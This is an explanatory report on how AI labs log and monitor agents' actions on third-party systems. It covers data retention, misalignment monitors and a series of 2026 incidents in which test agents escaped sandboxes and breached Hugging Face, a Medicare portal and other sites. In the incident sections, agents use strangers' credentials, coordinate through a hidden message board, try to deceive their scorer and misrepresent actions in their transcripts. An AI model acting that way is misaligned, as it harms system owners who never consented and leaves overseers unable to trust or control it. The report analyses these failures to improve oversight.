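# Monitoring deployed AI agents for actions on third-party systems: what frontier labs do, why, and what it would take

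## What a lab can see of an agent at work

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. People use agents to write software, answer customers, fill in forms and gather information from websites. The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, sell finished agents and also sell access to the underlying models so that other companies can build their own. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its Claude models, notes that there is no generally agreed definition of "agent". It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is close to the definition above.

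Many of those actions involve a third-party system, a computer system that belongs neither to the lab nor to the person or organisation the agent works for. When a company's agent opens a supplier's website, the supplier's server is the third-party system. An agent that can open a page there can often also log in, send data, post a message or run code, and the server's owner may not have agreed to any of this. Whether the lab can notice these actions depends largely on whose computer carries them out and who keeps the records.

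### How a tool call travels

A language model opens a web page by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a piece of software and gives it inputs, such as "open page" and an address. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI describes the same sequence for its models. The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of available tools, receives a tool call, runs the code and sends back the output. The agent repeats this loop until the model produces a final answer or something interrupts it.

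The software that carries out the request can run on the customer's machines or on the lab's. On Anthropic's API, the customer's machines run the tools that execute commands, edit files and control a desktop or a browser, while Anthropic's servers run web search, page fetching and a sandbox for code. Anthropic says that tools customers define and run themselves make up the "vast majority" of the traffic. OpenAI also offers both arrangements, with containers on its own infrastructure for customers who do not want to run code themselves.

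An agent's action on a third-party system leaves records with different parties. The transcript (the record of the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results) has to pass through whoever runs the model, because the model works from it. Whoever operates the machine that ran the tool holds the network log, a list of the connections the machine has opened. The owner of the third-party system may also keep a log of visitors. These records may not match. For example, a single tool call can start a script that opens hundreds of connections, but the transcript will contain only the command and whatever the script printed, which may be very little.

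### The settings in which a model runs

How much a lab can see of an agent's work depends heavily on the setting. In training and testing, the model works in environments that the lab or an outside evaluator has set up. In internal deployment, the lab's own staff use the model for practical work. Customers reach a model through the lab's own products, its API, or a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run.

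| Setting | Who runs the tools | Who holds the transcript | Who holds the network logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The lab or an outside evaluator | The lab, and the evaluator if there is one | Whoever operates the test environment |
| Internal deployment | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| The lab's own products | The lab for hosted browsers and code runners; the user's machine for local agents | The lab, at least for a time; the user's machine too for local agents | The lab for hosted tools; the user or the user's employer for local ones |
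| API | Mostly the customer; the lab for hosted tools | The customer; the lab for a limited time, or not at all under zero data retention | The customer; the lab for hosted tools |
| Cloud platform | Mostly the customer; the provider of any hosted tool | The customer; the cloud provider or the lab for a limited time, depending on who operates the service | The customer; the provider of any hosted tool |
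| Downloaded weights | The user, or a hosting company the user picks | The user or that company | The user or that company |

The last column shows who could keep network logs. Those parties might not do so, and any logs they do keep might go unread.

Anthropic's study illustrates how much less a lab can see of an agent's work on its API than in its own product. In Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic can link requests together and follow a piece of work from start to finish. On the API it has "no reliable way" to group independent requests into sessions, so the researchers analysed 998,481 tool calls one at a time. They also could not tell whether an action had taken place, such as whether a customer's software executed a financial trade that Claude had ordered. Nor could they see whether a person later reviewed the agent's work.

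*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) argues that the companies that run agents for users are the natural place for oversight, because they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. That seems right for the text going into and out of the model, but it is much less true of what happens afterwards on the customer's machine. The paper also notes that the companies might leave their access unused for privacy reasons, and that oversight becomes much harder once users run agents on their own hardware.

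When customers use a lab's model through a cloud platform, the lab's access to their data depends on the service and sometimes on the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor, the party that handles the customer's data, for Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services) and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Amazon has that role on Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service that offers the same models, and AWS states that model providers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, writes in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Microsoft stores the records for OpenAI's models on Azure and that OpenAI cannot access them. Google Cloud, however, requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models, to share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse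 monitoring.

### An invented example: the supplier's prices

Suppose a furniture maker asks an agent to collect a timber supplier's current prices. The supplier's website shows prices only to customers who log in. The agent reaches the login page, looks for another source, and finds an access key that one of the supplier's programmers accidentally left in public code. It sends the key to the supplier's server, downloads the whole price list, and gives the furniture maker a table of the prices.

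The furniture maker may never learn about the key. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, describes this problem. A human supervisor may see only the final output and miss the event that mattered, which happened earlier in a tool call or on a third party's service. Somebody else may control the logs that would reveal it. How much the lab could find out depends on the set-up.

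**The lab hosts the browser.** This is the best position for the lab. It holds the transcript, which shows the login page, the discovery of the key and the use of the key in order. Because the connection to the supplier left from the lab's own machines, the lab can also keep a network log of the address, the time and the amount of data that came back. Its engineers can check the transcript against the log, and they could also cut the connection.

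**The customer's machine runs the tools.** This is the usual arrangement on the API. At each step, the furniture maker's software sends the lab the conversation so far and the newest result, so the lab receives the text of the login page and the tool call that contains the key. But the lab has no network log and knows what happened outside the conversation only from what the customer's software sends back. That software might have blocked the call, or the "supplier" might be a mock-up in a test. Anthropic believed that many of the apparent data thefts among the riskiest tool calls in its sample were evaluations. The conversation may also be incomplete, because developers often trim old messages or pass part of a job to a second agent with a new conversation. The lab could then receive a request in which an agent has a working key but nothing shows where it came from.

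**The customer has zero data retention.** Under zero data retention (ZDR), the lab does not keep a customer's prompts and responses once it has processed a request. An automated check can still examine the text as it passes through the lab's servers. According to a report by the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI (2026) on an OpenAI announcement of August 2026, OpenAI's ZDR-compatible safeguards had until then examined each interaction separately, and OpenAI was testing a replacement that examines related interactions together. If the supplier complains three weeks later, the lab has no transcript to search unless a check flagged the episode at the time. Anthropic, for example, may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for ZDR customers. But the check has to recognise the problem within moments, which is hard when the tool call looks like an ordinary login.

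In all these versions, the supplier has its own log. It records a request with a valid key, from an internet address that belongs to either the lab or the furniture maker, but it may not show that an agent was involved. Chan proposes agent identifiers to address this gap.

### The user's permission and the owner's permission

Even a complete transcript may not show whether the agent's action was unauthorised, because the agent needs permission from both the user it acts for and the owner of the system it enters. If the furniture maker had written "use any key you can find", the supplier would still not have agreed. Conversely, the supplier might publish a trial key for anyone to use, while the furniture maker has told its agent not to use any credentials.

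The transcript normally shows what the user authorised, though often in vague terms. The instruction "Get the supplier's prices" neither allows nor forbids using a key from a public web page. What the system's owner permits is mostly recorded elsewhere, in a contract, in terms of service that the agent never opened, or in an email in which the supplier sent the furniture maker a key of its own. A routine login and an intrusion can produce identical tool calls. Jenkins and colleagues argue more generally that organisations cannot identify a deviation, or attribute a fault, without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do.

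Labs have so far divided monitoring into two kinds, according to who is at fault. Misuse monitoring looks for people who use a model to do harm. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how this works for the Gemini API. Automated systems scan usage for breaches of Google's policy, such as harassment or dangerous content, and staff may review projects that keep raising suspicion. Google's responses to the customer range from sending an email to closing the account. Misalignment monitoring looks for a model that departs from what its user or developer intended. The supplier suffers the same loss whether the furniture maker told the agent to break in, which is misuse, or the agent found the key by itself and used it against the furniture maker's wishes, which is misalignment.

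OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system of the latter sort. It checks whether an agent is properly interpreting the user's instructions when the agent transfers or accesses sensitive data or makes destructive changes. A flag calls for a review, and does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a help page for users, asks them to compare the agent's recent actions with what they intended. Users can make that comparison, but they are poor judges of whether the supplier would have objected, and may have an interest in the answer. The procedure does not involve the supplier.

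### Recording, examining and stopping

Logging, monitoring and being able to stop an agent are different things, though they are easily confused. Logging means keeping records of what an agent did, whether or not anyone examines them. Monitoring means examining the activity, during or after the work, to find problems and respond. A lab can do either without being able to stop the agent.

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can block an agent's next step in some API request formats but not in others, even when the agent and the task are the same. For the models it covers, the system can both monitor and block when the format lets OpenAI's servers recognise that a new request continues an earlier conversation. In other formats it monitors and can alert the customer, but does not stop the conversation automatically. The system does not cover an older format, Chat Completions, although OpenAI says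 that other safety checks still apply to it.

When the customer's machine runs the tools, the lab stops an agent by refusing to answer its next request. The customer's software may still be holding tool calls it has not yet carried out, so OpenAI tells developers to stop dispatching actions once they receive the resulting error, and not to retry automatically. An alert that OpenAI has registered a block does not confirm that execution stopped.

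Timing matters as much as the power to intervene. A check before an action can prevent it, but asynchronous monitoring runs alongside the work or after it, so an action may be complete before a person or a system flags it. OpenAI's system is asynchronous, and the company warns that stopping a request does not undo what the agent has already done. In the example, the agent needs only seconds to send the key and download the price list, so it would already have the list if a flag arrived a minute later. The flag might still keep the agent from going back for more, and it would give the furniture maker a reason to call the supplier.

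The most familiar check before an action is a person's approval. Claude Code asks for this by default, but people loosen the setting with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they use it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is plausible, but an interruption, like an asynchronous flag, may come after the action. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. (Claude made these classifications from the text, and Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data.) Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Between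 October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled to more than 45 minutes, enough time for an agent to visit many third-party systems.

### How long labs keep API records

If nobody catches an action as it happens, an investigation depends on whatever records remain. Labs keep API records for a limited time, mainly to detect abuse, then delete them unless something has drawn attention to them.

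OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its documentation in early November 2026. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. This exception seems to cover a case like the timber supplier's, provided that someone raises the alarm before the 30 days run out. With OpenAI's approval, customers can keep their content out of these logs through one of two arrangements, ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. The second still lets them use features that store conversations for later.

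Anthropic's policy is slightly harder to determine because two of its documents describe the default differently. A June 2026 version of *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services where the customer controls storage. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Its developer documentation of November 2026 says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for a named group of its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Perhaps the safest reading is that 30 days is a maximum for most models and a requirement for that group. Customers can obtain zero data retention (ZDR) for the other models.

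Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days. For most models on Google Cloud, its separate cloud business, it logs prompts only after an automated classifier has detected suspicious activity, then keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers on certain contracts are exempt by default. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a comparable rule for most OpenAI models on that service, with flagged traffic kept for up to 30 days. If a provider keeps only flagged traffic, it may have no record to review when an agent does something that no classifier was looking for, which is also a weakness of zero data retention (ZDR).

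Some records last longer because the product needs them. OpenAI stores the working state of agents on its dedicated agents interface until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic does the same with session transcripts in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service. A lab may therefore keep records of a hosted agent much longer than it would if the customer had built the same agent on the plain API.

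Keeping records for 30 or 55 days is ample for catching a customer who sends similar abusive requests every day, but short for an intrusion that the victim has to discover. If the timber supplier reviews its access logs once a quarter, it could find the strange download almost three months later. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all ordinarily have deleted any unflagged API record of it.

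## Breaches during testing that went unnoticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran both the agents and the machines they worked on, so no customer's computer or privacy arrangement kept it from seeing the evidence. Even so, Hugging Face noticed the breach first. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach a week after the attack had ended, while investigating something else.

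### How the agents got out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a weakness in software and turn it into a working attack. In each task, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Instead, it relied on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The agents could still reach a shared internal service to install software packages.

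According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use, had a smaller role and ran with reduced safeguards.

On 8 July, agents got past the controls on the package service and reached the public internet. The next day they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and began using it as a base. They also found login details exposed online and used them to store material in a user's account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production servers, and within twelve hours they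 were running their own commands there. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 of these servers, collected credentials for several of the company's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched from 8 July and meant to keep apart. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to use the package service as a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

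The agents were trying to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198, some of which may be impossible, made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without carrying out the attacks, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check transcripts, so the agents gained nothing from this effort.

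Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. Any monitor that read the agents' reasoning would therefore have had fairly plain evidence.

The outside investigation had several limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew and when, and Hugging Face's account provides only a partial check.

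### Who noticed first

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The early actions took place on other companies' systems. Dubach, who summarises the same timeline on his website, writes that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore took about two days to find the agents and shut them out.

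Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

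OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package service. The alert was triggered by agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, including credentials for the security tool.

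On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own clean-up and had found the name of OpenAI's server while investigating. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, 13 days after the agents first reached the internet and ten days after they entered Hugging Face's servers.

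Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats the fact that OpenAI did not know about the breach as one of the report's main findings. How OpenAI found out seems at least as worrying, because the alert of 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of the breach only when Hugging Face traced the server name back to it.

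### Signs that OpenAI already had

The escape of 8 July was not the first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The earliest signs came from training, where agents were working on tasks much more ordinary than hacking.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not open them without internet access, so it tried to break into the package service to get online, but failed. On 13 May, an agent in another run, which did allow internet access, could not find a protein database file. It suspected the file was on Hugging Face and used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for it. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed credentials and used some of them to create a repository and set up a relay on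 Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that these three episodes are connected to the July breach, but in the last two, its agents had already used other people's credentials on the same third-party system. OpenAI does not say in its report when it learned of the three episodes.

Staff saw some of what was happening. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, where they found the message board and saw that agents were using the package service as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

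The agents overloaded the package service, which crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the crash found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, fixed the weakness they had found and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled this incident did not know of the message board or understand how much it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

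OpenAI's staff and security tools picked up relevant activity at least three times before the breach. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because on 27 June the responders correctly identified the test and the behaviour but let the run continue. OpenAI has since accepted that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

### Why no misalignment monitor was running

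OpenAI had systems that could have read the agents' reasoning as they worked. Before July it was already monitoring the chain of thought in many of its frontier training runs and in a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A later OpenAI post, summarised by Diario TI in October, describes the same gap. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary security tools, which monitor networks and accounts but do not examine what an agent is trying to do.

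OpenAI gave its reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI considered these the "highest-risk workloads" because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

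This ranking seems reasonable if a company can monitor only part of its work. An agent that helps OpenAI's engineers has legitimate access to the company's real code, where a mistake can do damage at once, while an agent in a sandbox has access to very little as long as the sandbox works. The computing power needed for monitoring may also have played a part, although OpenAI does not give it as a reason. The company estimates that its newer, broader system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

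But the cyber evaluations met most of OpenAI's own criteria for high-risk work. They ran highly capable models with tools, next to an internal service connected to the internet. Trouble was also more likely because the tasks called for hacking, the usual classifiers were off, and OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The ranking makes sense only if one assumes that the sandbox would contain the agents. By early July that assumption was hard to defend, since agents had got online in May and had taken over the package service in June. OpenAI fixed the particular weakness and restarted the evaluations without the monitors.

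The stated reason also does not explain the episodes in May, which happened during reinforcement learning, one of the two priorities. OpenAI says it monitored "many" reinforcement learning runs but does not say whether these were among them. When it later searched the records of a training run behind the internal research model, it found that the model had probed its environment increasingly often as training went on. Either the monitors did not cover that run, or they failed to detect the trend, or someone saw it and did not act.

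OpenAI believes its newer monitors would have made a difference. In its own replay of the breach, they raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that result. The agents also worked on falsifying their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented some of the agent's actions, always on a small scale, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and they are a reason to check transcripts against network records, which may be harder for an agent to falsify.

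### Breaches in other organisations' tests

Anthropic and Meta had each reported incidents similar to OpenAI's by 10 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The OpenAI case differs in that the agents had to defeat several controls to get out, but the affected organisations had not consented in either case.

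Google confirmed in September that its models had breached three companies during tests in May. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a test incident in August, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the companies that build the models.

| Incident | Date of action | Date of discovery | Who discovered it | Was live misalignment monitoring on? | Made public |
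|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exposed Hugging Face credentials used in training | 13 and 26 May 2026 | Not stated by OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: account at Organization 1 used in testing | 9–13 July 2026 | About 20 July | OpenAI | No | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breached in testing | 11–13 July 2026 | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
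| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 10 August |
| Google: three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August |

Only the July incidents at OpenAI have dates for both the action and its discovery. For Anthropic and Google, the date of disclosure sets an upper limit on the delay in discovery. This limit is three to four months for the earliest of Anthropic's cases and three to five months for Google's. Either company may have discovered its breaches much sooner and spent the rest of that time investigating them or warning the victims.

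The table probably makes discovery look quicker than it is. It can include only breaches that somebody found, and the best-documented one was unusually conspicuous because it involved hundreds of agents, a victim with a capable security team, and a crash and several alerts at OpenAI. A single agent that used one stray credential to fetch one file would leave far less to notice. OpenAI's account of what happened in May includes such a case but gives no date of discovery.

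### From tests to customers' use

None of this shows how often agents take unauthorised actions when customers use them. The figure of 700 agents out of tens of thousands comes from tasks that were deliberately offensive and sometimes impossible, with safeguards off and very large allowances for reasoning. Customers do not normally use models this way. The agent that did most of the damage ran on a model that OpenAI has never sold.

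OpenAI argues further that its products would have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes its belief, "based on retrospective testing", that the safeguards in its products at the time would have done so. The supporting evidence comes from three tests:

- The classifiers that screen customers' requests would have flagged the high-risk parts of the ExploitGym work as unsafe.
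- In a new evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of an OpenAI product.
- Auto-review, a mode in OpenAI's coding product Codex in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the records that OpenAI tested.

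These results make a repeat of the July breach through ChatGPT or Codex look much less likely, but they are OpenAI's own, and its technical report calls the second and third preliminary. They also apply less well to the API, where customers usually write their own instructions and run their own tools, and where a mode in Codex offers no protection. The classifiers can recognise ExploitGym as dangerous because each task openly asks for an attack, but a request to fill in a spreadsheet contains nothing they would flag.

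For this reason, we may learn more about customers' use from the episodes in May than from the larger breach. The agents in May had ordinary office and research tasks, and nobody had asked them to attack anything. They came across a file they could not open, which must happen to customers' agents all the time, and one of them used a stranger's credential to look for it. The furniture maker's agent in the earlier example did much the same. The comparison is imperfect, since the agents in May were still in training and had no reason to expect that a real person was waiting for the result.

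OpenAI's *Path to Astra* warns that a model with advanced cyber skills could take unauthorised actions that cause harm, even when no user intends harm. The warning covers both external deployment and internal development.

In testing, a lab can watch every machine, read every transcript and end a run without inconveniencing a customer. OpenAI had these advantages in July and still took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. In deployment, it has some safeguards that it had switched off for the test, but it often has far fewer records to check when a victim reports a breach.

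## OpenAI's search of its past agent records

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching the records of its earlier training and test runs for other organisations that its agents had affected. By 26 September 2026 it had notified more than 100. In the best-documented case, an agent got into an Australian government website about two months before OpenAI noticed.

### Sifting 50 petabytes

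To find an unauthorised action after the fact, a lab needs surviving records, a description of what to look for, and a way to search far more material than people can read. Someone must then judge each result and work out whose system the agent touched.

OpenAI has about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records to search, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, which summarises the company's update of 30 September. OpenAI estimates that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. Nobody could read the records by hand, though this estimate probably exaggerates the reading involved, since agents' records tend to contain files and repeated material as well as prose.

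OpenAI is searching its past agent records, working backwards month by month, for episodes in which a model altered a website or handled passwords, API keys or similar secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. After a broad search, AI models narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators examine each remaining case.

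The search uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. That is roughly $3 per chip per hour, so the figure may well cover only computing power and not the investigators' time. At that rate, a month costs about $15 million. OpenAI expects the search to take months and plans to use more computing power as it refines the process.

Each pass can discard real cases along with irrelevant ones. If each of the three passes kept a hypothetical 95% of the real cases it received, about 86% would reach the investigators. The description of what to look for also limits the search. The search should catch an agent that used a stranger's key or edited someone's web page, but it might miss one that only read a page its owner meant to keep private.

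Searching old records has some advantages over monitoring agents as they work. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination between agents that is visible only across the group. A later search can examine weeks of work by many agents together. Arora also warned of agents that edit their own activity logs. This is a bigger problem for a later search than for live monitoring, because a later search has little evidence besides the logs.

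### What OpenAI looks for and whom it tells

OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI has updated since July, now attributes the breach to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This wider view led OpenAI to include conduct that a security team might not count as an incident, such as posting on other people's websites.

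OpenAI sorts its cases into five categories and has published anonymised summaries of them. The examples below come mostly from incidents that have since become public. OpenAI did not assign these incidents to the categories, and the injection example is invented.

| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Getting round a restriction on who may see or do something | An agent reached the non-public part of an Australian Medicare statistics service |
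| Use of exposed credentials | Using a password or key that someone left in public view | Agents found an access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system |
| Query or command injection | Entering text that a website mistakenly carries out as an instruction | An agent types a database command into a search box, and the site runs it |
| Access to runtime internals | Reaching the inner workings of running software | A crime statistics site returned its configuration and operational logs to an agent |
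| Agent spam | Posting material that the site's owner may have to clean up | Agents used a public wiki as a message board |

OpenAI says all five categories arose during training and evaluation, though its public accounts mostly do not distinguish between the two. The agents came from its research environment, not from ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not attributed any of the categories to internal deployment.

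Many of these agents were allowed to use the internet. In a statement reported by Reuters and carried in The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI admitted that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". An agent with permission to browse can reach a third-party system without escaping its sandbox, so an alarm that detects sandbox escapes would not have caught it.

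OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or made its services less available. It also sends notices in some unclear cases, such as when it cannot tell whether the owner meant the information to be public. The company stresses that a notice does not mean an agent compromised a system or saw private information, so the figure of 100 organisations is not a count of break-ins. A month into the review, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident.

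Governments, universities and public agencies run some of the affected sites. OpenAI says this is because research tasks often direct agents to authoritative sources of public information. The company generally does not name the affected organisations, though they may identify themselves. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. MeriTalk asked OpenAI what had happened in these and other cases and received no response.

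The search also found that agents in the research environment had sent training and evaluation data to third-party services, as OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the data included users' images, which OpenAI was removing from hosting sites.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. OpenAI sets models many such questions during training and evaluation to improve their ability to find and interpret public information. This model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian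 breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account.

The agent went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. After having difficulty getting the figures, it examined technical information and source code and took unauthorised actions that gave it access to non-public material, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files there. Australian officials said the service is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

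As with the timber supplier's prices, the task was harmless and the agent treated an obstacle as part of the problem to solve. Arora argues that trying a different way after being denied access should have counted as a red flag. That seems right for this case, but a monitor that applied the rule literally would raise many false alarms, because agents constantly run into broken links and login pages and look elsewhere. A more useful rule would also consider what the agent did next. It would flag an agent for running commands on the server that refused its request, but not for trying another public website, which is normal.

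OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August. Between 10 and 24 September, the company notified the four Australian agencies it had identified by then, so the first notice came about four weeks after the discovery. It sent the warning about the portal to a generic email inbox that staff check only once a day, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The Australian government learned of the intrusion from that email, nearly three months after the agent entered the Medicare portal, whereas Hugging Face had found its intruders within about two days. Until the email arrived, Services Australia presumably had no reason to replace the credentials the agent had taken.

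Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October to a parliamentary committee on AI. He told the committee that the access should not have happened and that OpenAI should have handled its response better. His opening statement, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes from the Guardian, described access in ways the models "were not directed to". The written apology had said "not authorised to", which is the more serious admission, because an agent can do something its developer never told it to do without breaking any of the website owner's rules.

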